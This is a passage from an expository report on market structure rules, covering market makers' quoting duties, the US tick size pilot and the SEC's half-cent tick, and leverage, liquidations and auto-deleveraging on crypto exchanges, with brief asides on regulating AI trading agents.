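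Programs may also behave differently under stress. Hautsch, Noé and Zhang (2017) studied HFT in futures on German government bonds. Around scheduled economic news, HFT firms mostly acted as market makers, although they widened their spreads just beforehand. After the Brexit vote, they turned to aggressive bets on the direction of prices, which did not always make money. A firm that had described its program as a market maker would have been right on nearly every day, but wrong when the market was under stress after the vote. Bundesbank's *High-frequency trading can amplify financial market volatility* reports that in turbulent periods, HFT firms that take liquidity do more of the trading while those that supply it cancel orders. This combination, which no single firm's entry in a register would show, can make the turbulence worse.

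The objection is weaker against tags, because investigators who know which orders came from which source can study how the sources reacted to one another. Kirilenko and colleagues did this for 6 May 2010 with account-level records. Tags for each program would make such work more precise, particularly at firms that run many programs from one account. The findings are more useful for redesigning halts and price bands than for punishing anyone, since each firm may have acted sensibly. Making identifiers for AI agents comparable across owners would likewise help investigators study how different owners' agents reacted to one another.

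A supervisor with every firm's source code could, in principle, run the programs together in a simulated market and look for cascades before they happen. No single firm could do this, because none has access to all the others' code. Such testing would have been a stronger argument for collecting code than investigating accidents, though collecting it would also have put many firms' secrets in one place. None of the regimes in Germany, the wider EU, India, China or the United States requires such a joint test.

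## Duties on market makers to keep quoting

Tags and registers help investigators after a crash. Exchanges can also try to keep some buyers in the market during one by requiring market makers to quote prices. Early market makers left the market when prices became too volatile and waited for conditions to return to normal, according to the UK Government's *Minimum obligations of market makers*. Over time, exchanges began to require quotes of a certain size for a certain part of each day.

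Electronic market makers still have reason to withdraw from the market. When they expect to lose more to better-informed traders, they can widen their spreads, but wider spreads drive away the ordinary investors whose trades pay for those losses. *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024) explains that in a classic model by Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom, no spread lets a market maker break even once volatility is high enough. Market makers withdrew during the crash of 6 May 2010, and again on cryptocurrency exchanges in October 2025.

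### Quotes at one cent

On 6 May 2010, many US market makers already had a duty to quote. They had to post an offer to buy and an offer to sell, but could choose prices at which nobody would want to trade. A firm that wanted to stay out of the market could offer to buy at one cent and sell at $100,000. Traders call these placeholders stub quotes.

Stub quotes normally don't trade because better-priced quotes are filled first. On 6 May those better quotes disappeared, so market sell orders moved down the order book to the next buyer, which for Accenture was a stub quote at one cent. According to the SEC (2010), stub quotes accounted for a significant proportion of the trades that exchanges later cancelled.

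The SEC approved a ban that November, and it took effect on 6 December 2010. Market makers now had to keep their quotes within a set distance of the best price on any exchange:

| Shares | Time of day | Maximum distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered by the 2010 circuit breakers | 9:45 a.m. to 3:35 p.m. | 8% |
| Covered by the 2010 circuit breakers | Near the opening and close | 20% |
| Other exchange-listed shares | All day | 30% |

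A quote can drift another 1.5 percentage points from the best price before the market maker has to replace it. If the highest bid for a large company's share is $40, a market maker has to bid at least $36.80. It can leave that bid in place until the highest bid rises above about $40.66.

The ban removed the one-cent quotes but requires very little else. The minimum size is 100 shares, so the market maker in this example commits $3,680. Since 2013, the LULD price bands have also stopped most large companies' shares from trading more than 5% below their recent average price, so a bid 8% below the market is usually outside the band, where nobody can trade with it.

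### What exchanges ask for and what they pay

Some exchanges have designated market makers, firms that accept extra duties in return for payment or privileges. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) assigns one to each share it lists. Nasdaq has no equivalent for ordinary shares and relies mainly on the minimum duty that applies on all US exchanges. *Market Makers in Financial Markets* (Poser) compares the two models from the NYSE's perspective.

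In the EU, RTS 8, a MiFID II regulation, applies to firms whose algorithms already behave like market makers. If a firm quotes competitive buy and sell prices for at least half of the daily trading hours, on at least half of the trading days in a month, it must sign a written agreement with the exchange and keep quoting for at least half of each trading day. Euronext Paris had a stricter scheme before that, and *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?* (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes its terms as of 2013.

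| Scheme | Duty | Reward | Permitted absence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US minimum, including Nasdaq | 100 shares on each side, within 8 to 30% of the best price | Relief from some short-selling and settlement rules | Trading halts |
| NYSE designated market makers | The US minimum, plus the best price for part of the day, depth at several prices, and running the auctions | Higher payments for supplying liquidity | From the best price, for the rest of the day |
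| Euronext Paris, 2013 | Quotes on both sides 95% of the time, and the best price for part of the month | Lower fees, rebates and exemption from a tax on HFT | 5% of the time |
| EU, RTS 8 | Competitive quotes for half of trading hours | Set by each exchange, which must offer incentives in stressed markets | The other half, and "exceptional circumstances" |

The exceptional circumstances in RTS 8 include war, cyber sabotage, and volatility extreme enough to trigger halts in most instruments in a market segment. The US minimum has no exemption for volatile markets, but firms have little need for one because they may bid 8% below the market.

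Under NYSE's stricter duties, its designated market makers offered at least 1,000 shares within 2% of the best price for 43% of the trading day in S&P 500 shares and 22% in small companies' shares, according to the exchange's figures for 2021. That is far more than the US minimum, but still less than half the day.

Frankfurt's exchange has used a different incentive. According to *Designating market maker behaviour in Limit Order Book markets* (2015), its less traded shares need a sponsor to be traded continuously, and otherwise trade only in auctions with a specialist. The exchange checks every day that sponsors have met their quoting duties.

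### Whether it pays to stay

The Paris terms make it possible to compare what a market maker gains from a contract with what it could lose in a crash. Suppose that other traders fill €20 million of a firm's waiting orders every day. With a contract, the firm receives a rebate of 0.20 basis points on this volume. Without one, it would pay a fee of 0.55 basis points. The contract is therefore worth:

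€20 million × 0.75/10,000 = €1,500 a day

The firm could earn the spread without a contract, so the spread doesn't count. Now suppose that the market crashes on one of the year's 250 trading days. If the firm keeps quoting, it ends up with €10 million of shares that fall 2% before it can sell them, a loss of €200,000. Spread over the year, the contract is still worth having:

€1,500 − €200,000/250 = €700 a day

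A firm that intended to keep quoting through every crash would gladly sign the contract, but on the day of the crash it can save €200,000 by leaving. Even if the exchange were certain to cancel the contract, the firm would lose benefits of €1,500 a day, and it would take about 133 trading days, or just over half a year, to lose as much as it had saved.

In Paris, the exchange would probably not have cancelled anything. A market maker that had to quote for 95% of an 8.5-hour session could be absent for about 25 minutes a day. Bellia and colleagues studied 148 sharp falls in the shares of large French companies during 2013. These lasted 9.5 minutes on average, and nine in ten were over within 20 minutes. The market maker didn't even need to stop quoting during a fall, because quotes at any price counted towards the 95%, including bids far below the market.

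The actual sums in Paris followed the same pattern. Investment banks' market makers together lost about €2,800 in the average fall confined to one or a few shares, and earned about €25 in rebates during it. The year's 121 such falls cost them roughly €340,000 in total. They still made about €4.9 million in 2013 after fees, so they could afford to stay, but the contract gave them almost no reason to.

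Each firm's decision also affects the others. Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, models a market that contains trend-followers, "riders" who profit by trading ahead of them, and market makers who take the other side of the trend-followers' trades. For each unit it takes on, a market maker earns:

profit = spread − price impact of trend-followers × chance that the price keeps moving the same way

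In Aldridge's numerical example, the spread is 0.2 and the price impact is 0.3, so market makers break even when the price has a two-thirds chance of continuing in the same direction. Each market maker that stays makes new trends less likely to continue, so each departure makes it harder for the others to stay. The market makers therefore all leave at once when the trend riders' capital rises to 0.51 in the model's units. They return only after it falls below 0.21, because trends last longer without them and the first to return would lose money.

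A rebate makes this collapse less likely. By the same formulas, raising market makers' income per unit from 0.20 to 0.21 moves the point at which they leave to about 0.77 and the point at which they return to about 0.47. A fee on all traders can drive out the riders, but it gives nobody a reason to trade against the trend. Aldridge presents the market makers' sudden departure as a prediction for others to test. A companion study found no net trend-following in hourly cryptocurrency prices, so the model's main force may often be weak in practice.

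### When market makers withdraw

*Should Exchanges impose Market Maker obligations?* (Anand and Venkataraman, 2013) compares market makers with and without a duty in the same shares to see how much difference the duty makes. It uses Toronto Stock Exchange data on 1,286 shares in 2006. Toronto assigned each share one designated market maker, which had to keep the spread below a maximum and guarantee trades of a certain size. In return, the market maker paid lower fees and could claim 40% of incoming orders, up to a limit, ahead of traders who had been waiting longer. The exchange did not label voluntary market makers, so the researchers looked for accounts that traded like the designated ones.

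In the smallest companies' shares, voluntary market makers were active on only 12% of the days studied, compared with 78% for designated ones. On days with little trading in these shares, the voluntary figure fell to 4%, while the designated figure stayed above 70%. On days without voluntary competitors, designated market makers took on more risk, with their largest positions five to ten times as big as on other days, and they earned less.

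Across all shares, the volunteers were active more often on the most volatile days (42%) than on the calmest ones (31%). Volatile prices often come with busy trading, and a market maker may profit from them if it can quickly sell what it has bought. The volunteers withdrew when trading was thin or when most orders were on one side, since they could then get stuck with a position. In a crash, prices are volatile and nearly everyone is selling, so the one-sided orders probably affect the volunteers more than the volatility does.

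The revised version of the study, *Market Conditions, Fragility and the Economics of Market Making*, found that market makers cut back together, both within a share and across shares, including those of large companies. Designated market makers eased the resulting shortages of liquidity. But 2006 had no event like the crash of 6 May 2010, so the Toronto data mainly cover ordinary bad days.

The Paris data cover events closer to a crash, and they are less encouraging. In the 121 falls that affected one or a few shares, designated market makers bought while the price was dropping, as the exchange intended. The other 27 falls took place on two days, when 13 or 14 shares fell together. On those days designated market makers sold and slower traders bought. The banks among the market makers sold mostly towards the end of the fall, and by selling they avoided the losses they usually made in smaller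 falls.

Two days of data are not much evidence, although the result matches what Brogaard and colleagues found for HFT firms in general. Prices recovered only part of what they had lost, so the selling had some basis but pushed them too far. None of the 148 falls set off the exchange's own trading safeguards.

### Whether designated market makers improve the market

*Designated market makers still matter* (Clark-Joseph, Ye and Zi, 2017) uses two technical failures in the same week of July 2015, each of which closed one US exchange while the others stayed open. Liquidity fell across the whole market when designated market makers were removed, but did not change when only voluntary ones were. Studying these failures avoided the bias that can arise from simply comparing shares with and without designated market makers, since companies that hire one may differ from those that don't.

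NYSE's failure on 8 July lasted more than three and a half hours. The SEC's *Corporate Stock Trading Volume, Spreads and Depth Before, During and After* (2016) gives the average changes between 11:24 and 11:43 a.m., around the start of the suspension:

| | NYSE-listed shares | Nasdaq-listed shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spread | +47% | +2% |
| Value of shares on offer at the best prices | −20% | −3% |

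Spreads rose most for small companies, from 0.42% to 0.63% of the price. Large companies' spreads rose from 0.045% to 0.060%.

The other failure helps check whether losing any exchange would have had the same effect, but the check is imperfect. NYSE is the home market for the shares it lists, and before the failure it alone had the best price for 7 to 11% of the day, so some of the damage may have come from losing NYSE itself. Clark-Joseph and colleagues also describe the designated market makers' formal duties as mild, so the payments and privileges may have mattered as much as the duties.

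Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng (2018), in *Liquidity Provision Contracts and Market Quality*, studied an NYSE rule that gives designated market makers stricter duties and higher pay in stocks that trade fewer than a million shares a day on average. Stocks just below and just above this threshold should otherwise be similar. Those just below it had narrower spreads, more depth and more efficient prices. Duties and pay both change at the threshold, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

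A Chilean reform offered tax benefits to companies that hired designated market makers, and spreads narrowed. *Tax Incentives for Designated Market Makers* (van Kervel, Larraín and Sabat, 2025) attributes about half of the reduction to the market makers' duties, based on the distribution of spreads during the day.

### Why a contract can be worth paying for

The economic case for paying a firm to quote at a loss is that its losses to better-informed traders are those traders' gains, so they are not a cost to society. Suppose an investor needs cash and would gain 3 cents a share by selling today. The market maker charges 5 cents, of which 1 cent covers its real costs and 4 cents cover its losses to informed traders. The investor doesn't sell, although the sale would have created 2 cents of value, the 3-cent gain minus the 1-cent real cost. *Why Designate Market Makers?* uses this argument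 to support limiting spreads.

If a contract caps the charge at 2 cents, the investor sells. The market maker then no longer recovers its losses to informed traders, so somebody has to pay it. *Market Making Contracts, Firm Value, and the IPO Decision* (Bessembinder, Hao and Zheng, 2015) presents a model in which the company that issued the shares willingly pays the market maker, because investors pay more for shares that they can later sell at low cost. Without a contract, the lower share price may even discourage a company from going public. The contract helps most when a company's value is very uncertain and some traders know much more about it than others. This argument supports contracts for small companies' shares on ordinary days, but it doesn't establish that anyone will keep quoting in a crash.

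### Duties in a crisis

March 2020 should have been a good test of designated market makers, but NYSE and Nasdaq, which were competing to list the same companies, drew opposite conclusions from it. Poser, a research director at NYSE, wrote that designated market makers had limited the damage to the shares NYSE lists. Nasdaq's chief economist, Mackintosh (2020), disagreed in *Are Designated Market Makers Better in Stressed Markets?* He argued that NYSE's designated market makers and floor brokers handle most of their orders around the opening and closing auctions, and that spreads in NYSE-listed shares were worse.

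*Does Floor Trading Matter?*, by Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch, offers more neutral evidence from the same month. NYSE closed its trading floor on 23 March because of the pandemic, and spreads and pricing errors then increased in the affected shares compared with others. But the closure removed people from the floor without changing the market makers' duties, so the study measures the value of human traders.

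Critics object that these duties constrain firms least in a crisis, when they would be most useful. *Tantrums in the fog*, from City St George's, adds that mandatory market making treats the symptoms of a fragile market but not its causes. The stub quotes of 2010 and the Paris data support the first criticism, because in both cases firms could technically meet their duties while leaving investors with nobody to trade with.

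Both schemes were also badly designed for a crisis. Market makers could meet their duty with stub quotes because it set no useful limit on price. The Paris contract measured presence over whole days and months, and paid nothing extra for staying in a falling market. Exchanges could instead measure quotes near the best price minute by minute, and pay more for them when prices fall fast. For falls in single shares this looks affordable, since €340,000 would have covered the banks' losses in Paris for a year. RTS 8 moved in this direction by requiring incentives for stressed markets. Regulators can also support market makers with a larger tick size, which keeps spreads wide, but that pays them on calm days too.

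A market-wide crash costs market makers much more. On 6 May 2010, long-term investors sold about 30,000 more E-mini contracts than they bought. A firm obliged to buy that excess and hold it through a fall of 55 points would have been down more than $80 million before prices recovered, without knowing that they would. Few firms would accept an unlimited duty on those terms, and one that did might fail and have to sell everything. A workable duty therefore needs a size limit, which market makers may reach within minutes. Anand and Venkataraman note that most exchanges rely on trading halts in extreme events, because designated market makers could not afford to stabilise the market.

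## The tick size pilot, a randomised test of a market rule

Like payments tied to a duty to quote, a wider tick size can keep market makers in the market. The tick size is the smallest allowed step between two quoted prices, and widening it lets market makers earn more on each trade. From 2016 to 2018, US exchanges tested a wider tick on the shares of about 1,200 randomly chosen companies. None of the other rules covered so far has had a randomised test on this scale in a real market.

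### What a wider tick does

Suppose market makers are willing to buy a share at $10.01 and sell it at $10.03. They can quote those prices with a one-cent tick, but with a five-cent tick the nearest prices they can quote are $10.00 and $10.05. An investor who buys 100 shares and then sells them loses $5 to the spread instead of $2, and most of the extra $3 goes to market makers.

A wider tick also changes how market makers compete. With a one-cent tick, a firm can get ahead of its rivals by bidding a cent more. If the tick is five cents, nobody can quote between $10.00 and $10.05, so the firms' orders wait at those two prices and the exchange fills the earliest ones first. If 3,000 shares are waiting at $10.00 and investors sell only 500 there before the price moves, only the firms at the front of the queue earn anything. Firms therefore race to be first whenever a new price becomes available.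 The economists Chen Yao and Mao Ye have argued that wide ticks reward speed for this reason.

In a share whose spread is already wide, a wider tick can narrow the spread. Suppose the best prices are $10.00 and $10.20. With a one-cent tick, a rival can get ahead of a waiting bid at $10.00 by bidding $10.01, which costs almost nothing. With a five-cent tick, the rival has to bid $10.05. Waiting orders are then more likely to trade, so people have more reason to post them. *U.S. Tick Size Pilot* (Rindi and Werner, 2019) draws on a model in which this narrows the spread in such shares, while the spread widens in shares whose spread used to be smaller than the new tick.

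### How the pilot came about

The US tick fell from an eighth of a dollar to a sixteenth in 1997 and to one cent in 2001. Some people in the industry blamed the one-cent tick for a decline in the number of companies going public, arguing that market makers now earned too little on small companies' shares to support those companies. In the JOBS Act of 2012, a law meant to help small companies raise money, Congress told the SEC to study the question. SEC staff reached no firm conclusion and advised against raising the tick without more evidence. At a public discussion in 2013, many participants thought other causes mattered more, but there was broad support for a trial.

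The SEC's *Joint Industry Plans; Order Approving the National Market System Plan* (2015) sets out the pilot's design, which the exchanges and FINRA drew up. Of the 77 comment letters on the plan, 33 were generally in favour and 20 against. In two letters, the estimated cost to investors was $200 million a year or more.

The pilot covered the stocks of companies worth up to $3 billion, with a share price of at least $2 and an average trading volume of no more than a million shares a day. The exchanges sorted the stocks into thirds by price, by company value and by trading volume, which gave up to 27 categories. They then drew stocks at random from every category to give each group a similar mix. Each of the three test groups got 400 stocks, and the rest formed the control group, which the SEC expected to have about 1,400. By 31 October 2016, when the new rules applied to all the test stocks,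 the test groups had 397, 394 and 395 stocks and the control group had 1,189.

| Group | Quotes | Trades | Trade-at rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | One-cent steps | As before | No |
| Group 1 | Five-cent steps | As before | No |
| Group 2 | Five-cent steps | Five-cent steps, with exceptions | No |
| Group 3 | Five-cent steps | Five-cent steps, with exceptions | Yes |

The main exceptions were trades at the midpoint between the best bid and ask prices, negotiated trades, and small investors' orders that a broker filled at slightly better than the best price.

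The trade-at rule concerned "dark" venues, which match orders without displaying quotes. If the best selling price on an exchange is $10.05, a dark venue can normally sell at $10.05 too, even though it didn't help set that price. In Group 3, it had to offer a meaningfully better price or leave the trade to the venues that displayed the quote. This was stricter than the trade-through rule, which only prohibits worse prices. Orders of at least 5,000 shares or $100,000 were exempt from the trade-at rule.

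The SEC declined to say in advance what result would count as a success, because it feared that a target would influence how traders behaved. The pilot ended on 28 September 2018.

### Average effects

Rindi and Werner compared the eight weeks before the pilot with the eight weeks after the exchanges had fully introduced it:

effect of the wider tick = change in the test shares − change in the control shares

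The table applies this to Group 1, where only the quotes changed. The profit figures combine all market makers in a share and cover a longer period, March 2016 to May 2017.

| Average per share | Group 1 | Control group | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quoted spread | +3.11 cents | +1.57 cents | +1.54 cents |
| Effective spread | +2.27 cents | +0.49 cents | +1.78 cents |
| Shares on offer at the best prices | +2,319 | +142 | +2,177 |
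| Shares traded per day | +66,090 | +70,666 | −4,576 |
| Market makers' profit per day | +$288 | +$197 | +$91 |

The wider tick raised the cost of a small trade by almost half. Market makers earned more, as Congress had hoped. Trading volume rose in both the test and control groups, so the wider tick was probably not the reason, and the small difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

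Quoting in five-cent steps caused nearly all of this, and making investors trade in five-cent steps as well added little. The trade-at rule reduced what market makers earned per share by 17 to 19% of its level before the pilot, apparently because orders moved from dark venues to exchanges and increased competition there. In *The Price Effects of Liquidity Shocks*, Albuquerque, Song and Yao (2019) also found that trading in dark venues fell significantly in Group 3.

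### Narrow and wide spreads

These averages combine very different shares. Before the pilot, about half of the test shares had an average spread of five cents or less, and a quarter had one of ten cents or more. Rindi and Werner estimated the effect of the five-cent quotes on each kind, relative to similar control shares:

| | Spread of 5 cents or less | Spread of 10 cents or more |
| --- | --- | --- |
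| Quoted spread | +3.19 cents (+112%) | −2.60 cents (−12%) |
| Effective spread | +2.31 cents (+128%) | Almost unchanged |
| Shares on offer at the best prices | +3,450 (+326%) | +456 (+82%) |
| Volatility | Higher | Lower |
| Trading volume | No clear change | No clear change |
| Average trade size | +12% | +6% |
| Market makers' gain per share after five minutes | +0.93 cents | No clear change |

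The last row is the effective spread minus whatever the market maker loses when the price moves against it over the next five minutes.

In shares with narrow spreads, trading costs more than doubled. The large increase in depth overstates the improvement, because orders that used to wait at five different prices now had to share one. Rindi and Werner cite a study by Todd Griffith and Brian Roseman, who counted orders further into the book and found that total depth in these shares stayed the same or fell. Trades were larger, perhaps because big investors no longer had to split their orders into such small pieces, and this may have offset some of the extra cost. Volatility may have risen partly because prices on a five-cent grid move in bigger jumps.

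The trade-at rule also had its clearest effects in these shares. Carole Comerton-Forde and colleagues, also cited by Rindi and Werner, found that the rule moved trading from dark venues to "inverted" exchanges, which pay traders for taking liquidity. Spreads also narrowed somewhat compared with Group 2.

The apparent improvement in shares with wide spreads is fragile. Their quoted spreads fell only relative to the control shares. Spreads in similar control shares rose by about five cents over the same weeks, so those in the test shares must have risen by about 2.4 cents. The relative improvement is also not statistically clear when the comparison includes every share with a spread above five cents. The amount investors actually paid hardly changed either way.

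The wider tick therefore gave market makers no extra pay in the least liquid shares, where they were most needed, because spreads there were already ten cents or more, well above the new five-cent minimum. It raised their pay in shares where competition between them had kept the spread below five cents.

### Slower prices, better research

Researchers disagree about whether the wider tick made prices more accurate. Trades in the test shares moved prices about 50% more than before, relative to the control shares, and Rindi and Werner take this as a sign that prices absorbed information faster. But Albuquerque and colleagues measured the reaction to news directly and found that prices in the test groups responded more slowly, both to company news and to economic news, and strayed further from their estimated true values. The direct measure seems more convincing, because trades can also move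 prices more when a market is less liquid.

*Tick Size Tolls* found a benefit before earnings announcements. In the test shares, algorithmic trading declined, more people looked up company filings on the SEC's website, and prices became a better guide to the next quarter's earnings. This benefit is compatible with a slower reaction to news. If fast programs trade less, prices may take longer to adjust once news is out, while investors who do their own research beforehand can keep more of the profit from that research.

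The decline in algorithmic trading is slightly at odds with the argument that wide ticks reward speed. Algorithmic trading may have declined because the best prices change less often when ticks are wide, so programs have fewer quotes to update. If so, being first in the queue could be worth more even though programs sent fewer orders.

### The dispute over share prices

If a share costs more to trade, investors may pay less for it. Albuquerque and colleagues found that between September and November 2016, the prices of test shares with small spreads fell by 1.75 to 3.2% relative to the control group, a loss of about $2.6 billion in market value. Test shares with large spreads showed no effect, which fits the evidence on trading costs.

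Two SEC economists, Pachare and Rainer (2018), reached a different conclusion in *Does the Tick Size Affect Stock Prices?* They found no unusual price movements in response to the exchanges' announcement of which shares were in which group, even for shares with spreads below five cents. The announcement came in early September, about a month before the first ticks changed. If investors predicted the pilot's effects correctly, the wider tick did not affect what companies were worth.

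Both findings could be right if investors failed to foresee the damage. But anyone who did foresee it could have gained 2 or 3% within three months by selling the test shares in September and buying similar control shares. The lists of shares were public, and professional investors seem unlikely to have overlooked a gain that large.

The size of the loss is also hard to explain. Albuquerque and colleagues roughly estimate that the extra trading costs investors could expect to pay account for only 18% of the fall in Groups 1 and 2, and 10% in Group 3. The rest would have to come from investors demanding a higher return, for instance because prices adjusted more slowly and made the shares riskier to hold. They found some support for this in the investment horizon of the institutions that held the affected shares, which became longer, but only by 2 to 4%.

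They also found no jump in prices when the pilot ended. They had predicted this, because everyone knew the end date and prices could recover gradually beforehand. But there would also have been no jump if the wider tick had never lowered prices. An earlier draft by Albuquerque, Song and Yao put the loss at about $7 billion, so the estimate seems to depend a good deal on the method. The period also included the US presidential election of November 2016, which may have moved some industries much more than others, and the exchanges had not balanced the groups by industry. A small loss in the shares with narrow spreads is plausible, but the figure of $2.6 billion is doubtful.

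### The control shares changed too

A control group is supposed to show what would have happened without the new rule. The control shares kept their one-cent tick, yet their quoted spreads widened by about a fifth. Rindi and Werner considered whether something may have affected all small companies' shares that autumn, or whether the pilot itself may have been responsible. Market makers may have moved their attention and money to the more profitable test shares, leaving less competition in the control shares.

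To tell these apart, they compared the control group with similar shares outside the pilot. Of these, 90 had narrowly missed the criteria on price, company value or volume, and 68 had been on the original list until the SEC applied its full criteria in September 2016. If something had affected all small companies' shares, the shares outside the pilot should have changed as much as the control shares. But quoted spreads rose by only 7% in the 90 near misses, compared with 22% in the control group, and fell in the other 68. Trading volume in the shares outside the pilot rose only about half as much as in the control group.

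Most of the change in the control group's spreads therefore seems to have come from the pilot. The outside groups are small, and their shares must differ from the control shares in at least one respect, because otherwise they would have been in the pilot. But two outside groups chosen in different ways produced similar results. Nobody has directly observed market makers moving from one group to the other, so that part of the explanation is still a guess.

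If it is right, the usual calculation understates what the pilot did. Suppose the near misses show how the control shares would have fared without it. About two thirds of the control group's increase of 1.57 cents, or 1.07 cents, was then a side effect of the pilot. The full effect on Group 1 becomes:

1.54 + 1.07 ≈ 2.6 cents

That is about 70% more than the simple difference of 1.54 cents. It casts further doubt on the finding that spreads narrowed in shares whose spreads were already wide, since the pilot may only have harmed those shares less than it harmed their controls.

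The pilot can't directly show what would happen if every share had a five-cent tick. During the pilot, market makers could move from control shares to the more profitable test shares, but they would have no such reason to move if all ticks were equally wide. In an earlier draft, Rindi and Werner pointed out that spreads might therefore widen more, and depth increase less, under a general rule than in the pilot.

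### What random assignment added

Researchers studying other market rules had to find a comparison group afterwards, such as the foreign shares used to judge Italy's fee on order messages. In the pilot, the exchanges formed the control group beforehand, and companies could not choose whether to take part. A researcher who only compared Group 1 before and after the change would have concluded that the wider tick raised trading by 66,000 shares a day, though the tick did not cause that increase. They would also have put the gain in market makers' profits at $288 a day, about three times the difference between the groups.

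The three test groups also let researchers separate the effects of rules that a regulator might otherwise have introduced together, as TSX Alpha did with its speed bump and new fees. Only Group 3 had the trade-at rule, so researchers could see that it worked against the five-cent tick by cutting market makers' earnings.

Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but it doesn't stop traders from moving between them afterwards. Rindi and Werner could detect this problem only because some similar shares happened to be left out of the pilot. A regulator planning another trial could deliberately leave out such a group, preferably of shares that different market makers trade. Anyone testing a rule on some AI agents and exempting others would need a similar precaution, since the exempt agents may react to the rule too.

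The pilot also provides little evidence about crashes. The main results come from eight weeks that were fairly ordinary, apart from some turbulence around the election. They show that a wider tick pays market makers more in some shares, but not whether the extra pay would persuade them to stay in the market when everyone is selling. Because the SEC had not defined success, supporters could point to the higher profits and opponents to the higher costs.

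### From five cents to half a cent

The SEC has since moved in the opposite direction. In September 2024 it adopted a half-cent tick for stocks priced at $1 or more whose average spread is close to one cent, where the one-cent tick may be keeping the spread wider than competition would. Katten's *SEC Revises Tick Size, Access Fees and Round Lot Definition* explains that each listing exchange has to calculate the average spreads twice a year. Spreads from January to March determine the tick from May to October, and those from July to September determine it from November to April. According to Davis Polk's *Reg NMS resized*, the SEC estimated that almost 1,800 stocks would get the smaller tick. These stocks account for about 66% of all shares traded in the US.

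No share has traded under the new rule yet. Cboe and others challenged it in court, and the SEC suspended it in December 2024 until the case was over. The court rejected the challenge in October 2025, and the SEC then gave the industry until November 2026 to comply. In June 2026 it postponed the date again, to November 2027. The SEC's stated reason, in its *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026), was that exchanges and brokers already had too many other changes to make that year, including the start of overnight trading. One industry group had warned that so many changes at once would make errors more likely.

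The rule may change again before it takes effect. Gayed reported in October 2026 that the SEC intends to rewrite the tick size and its limit on the fees exchanges charge for access to quotes. Lyudvig (2026) reported in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* that proposals could come in early 2027.

In its *Letter to the SEC on Appropriately Calibrating Tick Sizes and Access Fees* (2026), the market maker Citadel Securities asked for another pilot first, with test and control groups drawn from a limited set of liquid shares. The request is reasonable, although Citadel Securities earns money from spreads and so has an interest in delaying a rule that would narrow them. The earlier pilot suggests that a smaller tick will reduce trading costs wherever the present tick keeps the spread from narrowing, and that fewer shares will be on offer at the best price. We can't infer the size of these effects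 from that pilot, because it raised the tick in small companies' shares, whereas the new rule would lower it in some of the busiest shares in the market.

If the SEC goes ahead without a pilot, researchers could still compare shares with average spreads just below the cutoff, which will get the half-cent tick, with those just above it, which will not. Chance will decide many of these cases afresh every six months, so for shares close to the cutoff the comparison would be nearly as good as a randomised trial, though market makers could again move from one group of shares to the other.

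## Cryptocurrency exchanges, which lack most of these rules

The tick size pilot changed one rule for some shares and left it unchanged for similar shares. Cryptocurrency exchanges are a much rougher comparison. They have order books, market makers and fast trading programs like those in the stock market, but few of the rules that regulators adopted after 2010. On 10 October 2025, bitcoin fell by as much as 15% on these exchanges and many smaller coins fell by more than half, largely within an hour.

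### One company, open at all hours

Crypto exchanges never close. A single company usually runs the order book, holds customers' money, decides how much they can borrow, settles their trades and manages the fund that covers unpaid losses. Reverre, writing for the financial data group LSEG, points out that separate regulated firms do most of these jobs in traditional markets.

Crypto exchanges also allow far more leverage, which is the size of a position relative to the trader's own money. Some offer 125 times, compared with 10 to 15 times for share-index futures at CME Group, according to Chitra's *Autodeleveraging* (2025). White notes in *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown* that stockbrokers typically allow 2 to 4 times.

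Seward & Kissel's *Gone in 60 Seconds* explains that each crypto exchange either has its own system for halting trading or has none. If one exchange halts trading in a coin, the coin keeps trading on the others. No rule keeps prices within common bands across exchanges, as Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) does for US shares, and market makers generally have no duty to keep quoting.

Exchanges do have other safeguards. They demand collateral, close a customer's position before the collateral runs out, and keep an insurance fund. As a last resort, many close other customers' winning positions to cover a debt. Some also have circuit breakers or a backstop fund that takes over failing positions. Most of these measures protect the exchange from its customers' debts, whereas halts and bands are meant to protect the price.

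### A leveraged position in a falling market

Most crypto trading is in perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. In 2024, centralised exchanges handled about $58.5 trillion of them, more than three times their trading volume in the coins themselves. Traders with long positions gain if the price rises, and traders with short positions gain if it falls. When the contract costs more than the coin, the longs pay the shorts a regular "funding" fee, and when it costs less, the shorts pay the longs. The fee gives traders a reason to push the two prices together.

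Chitra's main example is a trader who posts $1,000 to open a $10,000 long position. Suppose that this is 100 coins at $100 each. The trader's equity, meaning what would be left after closing the position, is:

equity = $1,000 + 100 × (current price − $100)

| Price | Equity | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $1,000 | The trader opens the position |
| $95 | $500 | The position stays open |
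| $91 | $100 | The exchange starts a forced sale |
| $90 | $0 | The trader's money is gone |
| $88 | −$200 | The account is in debt |

The software that makes these forced sales, or liquidations, is called the liquidation engine. It starts selling at $91 to leave a margin for error. If it sells at $90 or more, the trader's collateral covers the whole loss. If too few buyers are waiting and it gets only $88, the account owes $200, which the insurance fund pays.

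The forced sale can itself push the price down to the next trader's limit. Suppose that two others hold 100 coins each, also at ten times leverage, and that every forced sale lowers the price by $1:

| Trader | Bought at | Forced sale at | Price after the sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $100 | $91.00 | $90.00 |
| B | $99 | $90.09 | $89.00 |
| C | $98 | $89.18 | $88.00 |

If the order book were twice as deep, A's sale would lower the price only to $90.50. B would keep the position and the chain would stop.

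Many customers use one pool of collateral for all their positions, so a loss on a small coin can also force the sale of their bitcoin. Each exchange has good reason to sell immediately. If it waited to spare the market, other exchanges' sales could lower the price first and leave it with its customers' debts. This produces a collective failure even though every liquidation engine works as its owner intended.

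### Closing the winners' positions

When the insurance fund can't cover the debts, the exchange uses auto-deleveraging (ADL). Instead of selling A's coins at $88, it closes A's position against another trader's short position. That trader could have bought back at $88 but must instead buy at $90, the price at which A's money ran out. The trader gives up 100 × $2 = $200 of profit, which covers the debt.

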